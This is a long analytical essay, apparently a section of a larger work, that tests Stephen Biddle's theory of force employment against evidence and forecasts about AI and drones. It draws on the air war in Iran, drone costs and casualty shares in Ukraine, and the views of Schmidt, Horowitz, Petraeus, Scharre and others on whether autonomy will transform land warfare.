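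In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an August 2026 essay for *Noema*, the defence analyst John Arquilla uses the war to argue that AI cannot rescue strategic bombing, the attempt to win by attacking an enemy's homeland from the air. He blames an obsession with speed. He calculates that each target received just under three minutes of consideration, based on an average of about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks. This assumes that staff examined targets one at a time. Several teams working in parallel would have had longer for each.

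His main example is a first-day strike on a primary school in Minab, which killed over 170 people, most of them students, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Arquilla attributes the strike to data from before the school opened a decade earlier, which nobody checked against recent satellite images. Fusing more sources does not correct an old record unless a person or program detects that the sources disagree. Biddle's comparison with Savo Island applies because the United States had the system but did not use it well enough to catch the error.

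The Iran war is only indirect evidence for a theory of land war, because it was a campaign of air strikes and missiles. Arquilla also lists earlier bombing campaigns, fought without AI, that failed or achieved little, including those in Korea and Vietnam, so one cannot tell from the outcome in Iran how much Maven added. The war does show that striking far more targets need not produce the political result the attacker wants. Arquilla's scepticism does not extend to the front in Ukraine, where he calls drones that finish their attacks under AI control a "quantum leap" in tactics.

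### What it costs to hit a foxhole

Biddle's point that a guided shell is wasted on a two-man foxhole assumes a price of about $100,000 per shell. Cheap drones change that calculation. If a drone costs $500, the average cost of a success is less than $100,000 as long as more than 1 in 200 drones succeed. This comparison favors the shell, because it assumes that every shell hits.

The $500 is a round figure from Defense News (2025), which contrasted drones with $5 million tanks. It is not a procurement price, but even a $2,000 drone would need only 1 success in 50 to break even. Lee says quadcopters that drop grenades cost a few thousand dollars. If one costs $3,000 and survives three flights, the average in the earlier RUSI estimate, each flight costs $1,000 and the break-even rate is 1 success in 100 flights.

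Success rates are harder to establish than prices. The attack on the two armoured tanks used more than 60 drones, which would cost a little over $30,000 at $500 each, or about $15,000 per tank. The tanks were unusually well protected, so a foxhole would probably take fewer drones. At the other extreme, GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* gives 80 percent as a rate that AI-guided drones could reach if they worked as hoped, rather than one measured in battle. At that rate, each hit would cost $625.

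Production figures suggest that the true success rate is well above 1 in 200. Ukraine made over 2 million FPV drones in 2024, according to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. If it had launched them all and 1 in 200 had succeeded, there would have been about 10,000 hits. That would be far too few to make drones the leading cause of Russian losses, since Ukraine claimed almost 15 times as many Russian casualties in the first year of the war alone.

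Dispersion therefore no longer protects two soldiers by making them too small a target to be worth attacking. Lee says it makes little sense to fire artillery at one man, but it does make sense to attack him with an FPV drone or a quadcopter carrying a grenade. Soldiers still have good reason to spread out, since massing would expose them to artillery again. When North Korean troops attacked in large groups in Kursk, Ukrainian artillery inflicted heavy casualties as soon as it could fire freely, and the North Koreans switched to smaller groups.

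Dispersion also forces the attacker to use a crew's time on each small target. AI could weaken this remaining protection, since Ukraine has many more drones than trained operators. Arquilla reports that one operator now often guides several drones towards the battle area and identifies targets before software takes over the attack. If that becomes routine, the shortage of operators will limit the number of attacks less than it does now.

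### Casualties per shell after drones became the main killer

Biddle's best evidence for gradual change relies on casualties per artillery round, a measure that made sense in 2023. One Ukrainian brigade commander estimated that artillery caused 90 percent of casualties that summer. By October 2025 the same commander attributed 80 percent to drones. When Lee asked more than 15 battalion and brigade commanders or their intelligence officers for the drone share, their answers ranged from 75 to 95 percent, and 80 percent was the most common. Kasapoğlu gives 70 to 80 percent for 2025.

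If drones cause 80 percent of casualties, shells can cause at most 20 percent. Biddle's estimate of 7.6 casualties per hundred rounds assumed that shells caused 85 percent. With a 20 percent share and the same totals for casualties and rounds fired, the estimate falls to about 1.8, slightly below his figure for the First World War. Total casualties are unchanged in this example, and the measure falls only because it excludes those caused by drones.

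It also credits casualties to a single weapon when several contributed. It credits only the gun when a drone finds the gun's target, and only the drone when a shell first strips the cover from a line of trees and the drone then kills the soldiers beneath. A better measure would divide casualties from all weapons by the number of troops exposed to them. For Biddle's argument to hold, that rate would need to rise gradually through 2024 and 2025.

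The 80 percent figure also doesn't measure lethality, because a weapon's share of losses can grow while total losses rise, fall or stay the same. Lee considers 80 percent a decent estimate, but he ties it to the way both armies now fight, with one or two men moving at a time. In a large conventional war involving NATO, he would expect artillery to be the main killer, at least initially. Counter-adaptation therefore partly explains the high drone share, because soldiers who spread out to escape shells became targets better suited to drones.

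### Ground, losses and other explanations

Russia continued to gain ground slowly in 2024 and 2025. Arquilla credits Ukraine's AI drones with helping to slow the Russian advance over the past year to less than the daily British rate on the Somme in 1916. The comparison also fits Biddle's thesis, since machine guns and artillery held attackers to a similar pace then without drones. Russia's losses did not force it to stop. Bronk called Russian casualties in this period huge but found that the Russian force in Ukraine was larger in 2025 than at any earlier point in the war.

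Drones are only one explanation for the static front. In *America's Drone Delusion*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Bronk (2025) points out that both armies lost much of their armour and many of their best units early in the war. He says these losses left neither able to conduct large combined-arms attacks after mid-2023. Minefields also slow attackers, and the threat of artillery and missiles keeps them from massing. Bronk argues that drones owe part of their success to these older weapons. He adds that Ukraine came to depend on drones partly because it ran short of shells and soldiers.

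Bronk gives more weight to glide bombs than to drones in explaining Ukraine's loss of key positions in 2024 and 2025. Russian aircraft release hundreds of them a week from over 40 miles behind the front, beyond the reach of most Ukrainian air defences. The bombs weigh 500 to 3,000 kilograms and can destroy deep, hardened positions that small drones barely damage. An analyst quoted in The Independent's *How glide bombs will shape the future of the war in Ukraine* (2026) made the same point about explosive power in July 2026. This is a problem for the view that AI is the decisive change. The bombs are also a problem for soldiers who follow Biddle's advice, because drones make it dangerous to leave the dugouts that the bombs can destroy.

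Ukraine's position had improved by 2026, when an analyst in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, an episode of the podcast The General and the Journalist, described Russian pressure as intermittent and Ukrainian casualties as falling. He attributed this partly to the declining performance of Russian units and partly to Ukraine's better use of drones. Among the Ukrainian causes, though, he gave much more credit to combining drones with infantry, artillery and other weapons. This is very close to what Biddle would expect, but it is one analyst's judgement, and he gave no figures that could separate the effect of better coordination from that of better drones.

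## Forecasts of an AI revolution in war and the premises of Biddle's that they reject

Fully autonomous weapons were still rare in late 2026, so the fighting up to then cannot settle whether AI will transform war. Forecasts of a revolution concern what will happen once such weapons are common. Some contradict premises that Biddle's continuity thesis depends on, but others conflict with it much less than their language suggests.

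### Whether soldiers can still hide

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has founded companies that develop drones for Ukraine. In a 2026 interview with Nathan Gardels, *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, he called the arrival of AI and drones in combat "the largest revolution in military affairs in history". In his view, what matters is how fast the whole army can see, decide, strike and update its systems, not how a drone or missile performs by itself. He expects sensors and drones to turn the front into a new no-man's-land where "anything that moves can be struck". He predicts that armies will then send robots in first, to absorb fire and clear the ground, and people last.

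Schmidt's forecast contradicts Biddle's premise that skilled soldiers can keep their exposure low while they advance. If Schmidt is right, attackers would lose more than defenders, because soldiers who stay under cover would be in less danger. His comparison with the First World War does not show that the problem of advancing has no solution, since armies developed the modern system to cross no-man's-land.

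Schmidt's own solution is to attack with robots. Exposure is dangerous in Biddle's theory because exposed soldiers die, but an army might be able to accept losing cheap machines. Attacks could then become possible again even if the defender saw everything. That would depend on how many robots an army could build and how many it lost on the way across, and Schmidt estimates neither.

Schmidt says that Ukrainian drone units caused 96 percent of Russian casualties in March 2026. That is slightly above the highest share Lee heard from Ukrainian commanders in 2025, but a weapon's share of casualties does not show how lethal it is. Schmidt adds that drone operators have become the most valuable targets on the battlefield. This fits Biddle's view as well as Schmidt's, because killing the operators is a way of adapting to drones.

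### Whether precision is too expensive to waste

Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote one of the 2005 essays on *Military Power*, made a more limited claim in *Autonomous Ukraine*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast recorded shortly before the war's fourth anniversary in February 2026. He said that war had entered an era of "precise mass". An American cruise missile costs about $2 million, while a one-way attack drone costs perhaps $10,000 to $100,000, so small states and militant groups can launch precise weapons by the thousand.

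Horowitz thus denies that targets can make precision uneconomical by spreading out, and the low price of attacking a foxhole with a small drone supports him. But he says that drones add "another layer" and that armies still need artillery and machine guns. He draws a comparison with Prussia's victory over France in 1870–71, when both armies had the technology but only Prussia had worked out how to use it well. He therefore agrees with Biddle that victory depends on how well an army uses its technology.

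If every army can buy cheap precision weapons, opponents will also differ less often in technology. Paul Scharre (2026), an analyst at CNAS, cites Biddle's finding that in land wars from 1956 to 1992 the opponents' technology was less than three years apart on average. Cheap drones could make battle deadlier for everyone and still leave the more skilled army with the advantage.

### Good drones or bad armies

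Antonio Salinas, a US Army officer, and Jason LeVay, who teaches at the Army's staff college, think that drones dominate in Ukraine because the armies there manoeuvre badly. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (2026), they compare drones to medieval cavalry. They argue that cavalry dominated because no state after Rome's collapse in the west could pay and drill large bodies of infantry. When the Swiss cantons managed to do so again, their pikemen beat mounted knights with formations much like those of ancient Macedon.

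The order of events gives them some support, because Russia failed to coordinate its infantry, tanks and aircraft on the way to Kyiv in 2022, before small attack drones became widespread at the front. But drones now make manoeuvre harder for any army, so bad manoeuvre is partly a result of drones as well as a reason they succeed.

In 2025 Salinas and LeVay described drones as the leading edge of a military revolution. They have since reversed that view, and write that the war was not the reason. Salinas changed his mind while reading 2,500 years of military history for his doctoral exams. Their reversal is therefore a new interpretation of the same battlefield evidence. They also admit that they may have judged Russia too quickly, by a Western standard that values manoeuvre and low casualties.

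Salinas and LeVay predict that a skilled army with air power would drive drone crews out of their hiding places and reduce drones to "deadly nuisances". Dougherty (2026), in *Achieving Breakthrough*, points to evidence against this. In recent exercises, Ukrainian drone units quickly defeated front-line NATO armour, and Hezbollah has done serious damage to Israeli forces in Lebanon with similar drones. Like the Hedgehog result, the exercises are weak evidence of how an army would fare once it had time to adapt. The fighting in Lebanon is stronger evidence against the prediction because Israel has both a capable army and a strong air force, although the damage does not show that drones can stop such an army.

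George Dougherty thinks robots, rather than tanks, can bring back manoeuvre. He compares US military leaders, who plan to clear a path for armoured forces with massed drone strikes, to the First World War generals who expected artillery to do the same for infantry. He wants new units built around robots that fly just above the ground and do the work of ground vehicles. The notes to a November podcast call such a unit a "maneuver swarm" (Dougherty and Wiley 2026, *Maneuver in the Robotic Age*). Dougherty likens the change to the move from horse cavalry to tanks.

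Biddle reads that history differently, because the Germans broke through in March 1918 with few tanks. But Dougherty could reply that new tactics opened a gap the Germans failed to exploit, which is also the difficulty in Ukraine.

*The Illusion of the Drone Dome* (Rivero, 3 December 2026), which applies Biddle's *Military Power* to drones, is the nearest thing to a reply from Biddle's side. Jorge Rivero argues that the US military cannot wait for a perfect defence because enemies will adapt to each one. For example, protective coatings can make drones less vulnerable to lasers. He proposes combining the available interceptors with jamming, deception, artillery and drones to blind the enemy in one place long enough to advance. Neither army in Ukraine has yet done this on a large scale, and jamming will help less as terminal guidance spreads.

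Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, is more hopeful about new equipment. He argues that drone swarms can restore the offensive, but only with a clear concept of how to use them.

### Whether autonomy needs a new way of fighting

David Petraeus, a retired general who commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Isaac Flanagan focus mainly on command in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026). They expect autonomous aircraft, ground vehicles and boats to fight together in formations as large as a battalion. If jamming cut the link to their commander, the machines would keep sharing information and choosing among the actions the commander had authorised. Petraeus and Flanagan predict that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose".

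Much of the essay restates Biddle's point about force employment. They argue that victory will go to the side that first works out how to use autonomous systems and then changes its training and organisation to match, even if its opponent has more drones. In May they made the same argument about the Pentagon's plan to spend $54.6 billion on autonomous warfare. In Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary, they warned that buying hardware without developing doctrine leads to waste. Biddle has long warned against buying equipment at the expense of skill.

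Biddle's modern system leaves many decisions to junior leaders, but Petraeus and Flanagan want commanders to specify much more in advance, including the permitted targets, the area, the time limit and what the machines should do when something unexpected happens. In one of their examples, machines may attack armoured vehicles inside a set corridor, but a person must approve any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school.

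On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre pointed out that people can act on ambiguous instructions, such as an order to defend themselves but not start a war. He was unsure whether AI would understand the consequences as people do. If it does not, an army that replaces junior leaders with software will gain speed but lose some of the judgement that the modern system relies on.

Petraeus and Flanagan offer little evidence that waiting for human approval loses battles. Their main example is an assault near Kharkiv in December 2024, when a Ukrainian brigade attacked with only unmanned systems and opened the way for infantry to take ground. People controlled the attack throughout, with pilots in separate places watching shared video and timing their moves by hand. The machines did not communicate with each other. The assault is good evidence for the value of careful coordination, but it does not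 show that an army gains by removing people from the decision.

### Whether people can keep up

Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, makes the strongest case that people will eventually be too slow. In the interview he described a "battlefield singularity", a term some Chinese scholars use for the point at which war moves too fast for people to control. Armies have squads, platoons and companies because no commander can give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. Software might direct 10,000 drones as one force that attacks from several directions and repairs its own communications network as it loses drones. An enemy would then have to hand more decisions to machines to keep up.

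He compares this to stock trading, where algorithms have caused sudden crashes before anyone could intervene. Exchanges can suspend trading, but armies have no equivalent.

The forecast contradicts Biddle's premise that people can adapt in time, but Scharre does not expect the change soon. He foresees more drones and isolated uses of autonomous weapons within five to ten years, small swarms in 15 to 20, and something like the singularity in perhaps 30 or 40. He expects cyberwar to reach that point much earlier. He says the main obstacle is that armies are slow to adopt new methods, so faster progress in AI would shorten the wait only somewhat.

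Even in a very fast war, people could change their methods between attacks. Scharre notes that missiles and vehicles would still take time to travel, and he expects a missile exchange to last hours and a ground invasion days or weeks. An army that survived the first attacks could hide better before the next. A war decided in its opening days would be a greater problem for Biddle's thesis. Armies in the First World War needed until 1918 to develop the modern system, and a two-week war would leave no time for that kind of adaptation.

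Jon Lindsay's skeptical article *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that AI succeeds in business because companies have plentiful data, stable rules and clear goals, all of which war tends to undermine. Lindsay revives an objection that the computer scientist David Parnas made to the Reagan administration's missile defence programme in the 1980s. Programmers had to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, but the enemy could change both on the day of battle, and nobody could test the software realistically beforehand.

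Lindsay joked that war "at machine speed" would always be ten years away, which is less convincing now that AI has been used to choose and rank targets in Iran. Ukraine's drones have also filmed the same enemy for years, providing the kind of data he thought war would lack. His objection is stronger for the first days of a new war, when the enemy uses decoys and tactics that are missing from the software's training data. Scharre agrees that armies should expect systems developed in peacetime to do worse in combat.

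Lindsay also accepts that a drone swarm might quickly defeat a present-day company of soldiers, but asks how likely it is that the company would not have evolved too. This is very close to Biddle's argument about counter-adaptation.

Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, examines the reasons for slow adoption in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). He sorts the obstacles into eight groups, including technical limits, military culture, industrial capacity and testing. He notes that the Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test.

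He also reports an official's estimate that image recognition raised the number of targets the US could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day in Iran, so something other than target processing probably limited the number of strikes. Steckler concludes that AI has made American airstrikes faster without changing how the United States fights.

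The barriers he describes are highest in peacetime or a limited war. He expects a total war with a country like China to lower most of them, perhaps too late to help. Petraeus and Flanagan report that Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, while NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that the American gap in military AI comes from institutions, not technology. Slow adoption would therefore not protect an army from an enemy that adopts faster, and Biddle's theory would predict a one-sided result if the two fought.

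### What counts as a revolution

The dispute is partly about the word "revolution". In the strict sense, a revolution in military affairs has to make existing forces obsolete. Schmidt's forecast comes close to this, because he thinks American doctrine still relies on expensive weapons designed for a different kind of war. Horowitz also speaks of a new era, but a new layer added to artillery and machine guns would not meet the strict definition.

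Salinas and LeVay write that revolutions in war are institutional before they are technological. Petraeus and Flanagan also want institutions to change quickly. These writers could agree on what drones have done so far and still disagree on whether to call it a revolution. Scharre predicts sweeping changes from AI but, in the same essay, cites Biddle to show that methods matter more than equipment.

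Other disagreements go beyond terminology. Schmidt would expect a skilled army to have great difficulty crossing ground that drones watch, even if the defence behind it was shallow, whereas Biddle would expect that army to break through. Petraeus and Flanagan think that requiring human approval will become a handicap that leads to defeat, which nothing in Biddle's theory implies.

### If AI changes force employment itself

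A more serious objection to Biddle is that AI could make some of the decisions about how armies use their troops and weapons, whereas most of these arguments treat it only as a tool. He treats technology and force employment as separate causes of battlefield outcomes, but software that plans attacks, coordinates units and revises tactics is both a technology and a part of force employment. This has begun on a small scale, with American staff using Claude to compare plans during the Iran war.

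Biddle's century of evidence comes from armies in which people did this work, so it cannot show how quickly armies will adapt once machines do much of it. He does not seem to have discussed this publicly, and the possible effects described here are inferences from his theory, not his predictions.

AI might spread the modern system to armies that could not master it before. Scharre notes that software costs almost nothing to copy, and he expects this to help weaker forces. A program studying aerial photographs could have shown the Republican Guard in 1991 that its sand heaps revealed the positions of its tanks. This was one of the two errors that Biddle corrected in his simulation.

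Ignorance is not the main reason armies fail at the modern system. Better advice from AI would not make exhausted soldiers dig or officers trust their sergeants. AI would help such an army more if it did some of the work itself, such as coordinating artillery or directing robots. A ruler who fears independent junior officers might also be more willing to delegate decisions to software he controls.

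AI could also widen the gap between strong and weak armies. Scharre expects every military to have access to similar models within months, so the advantage would go to those with the computing power to run them and the ability to reorganise around them. Britain, for example, developed aircraft carriers first but fell behind Japan and the United States, partly because it put the air force in charge of naval aviation. If the armies that already fight well also adopt AI best, their battles against weaker armies will become even more one-sided. Many people would call that a revolution, though Biddle's theory predicts this result when better weapons are used against unskilled opponents.

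Finally, AI might speed up both sides without changing the balance much. Suppose a new version of a drone works well for *d* days before the enemy counters it, and its makers then need *a* days to produce the next version. The drone is effective for *d*/(*a* + *d*) of the time. If both periods last 14 days, it is effective half the time, and still half the time if AI shortens both to 2 days. But if AI shortens only the makers' period to 2 days, the share rises to 14/16, or about 88 percent.

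Equal access to AI would not necessarily speed up both sides equally. An army can copy new software to thousands of drones far faster than soldiers can dig new trenches. In other cases the target has the advantage, because a crew can change the outline of its vehicle before engineers have collected enough footage to retrain the software that recognises it.

Machines would also change a part of the modern system that depends on fear. A robot gun would keep shooting under suppressive fire until something destroyed or blinded it, which would help defenders. But Scharre describes an argument by the scholar Kenneth Payne that defenders, who often fight harder because they are protecting their homeland, could lose that advantage if tireless machines did the fighting. Scharre finds the argument interesting but is not sure it is right.

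If AI greatly improved how armies fight, force employment would still help explain who won. Biddle's claim that results change only gradually would be harder to defend, because its historical support comes from how fast people have adapted.
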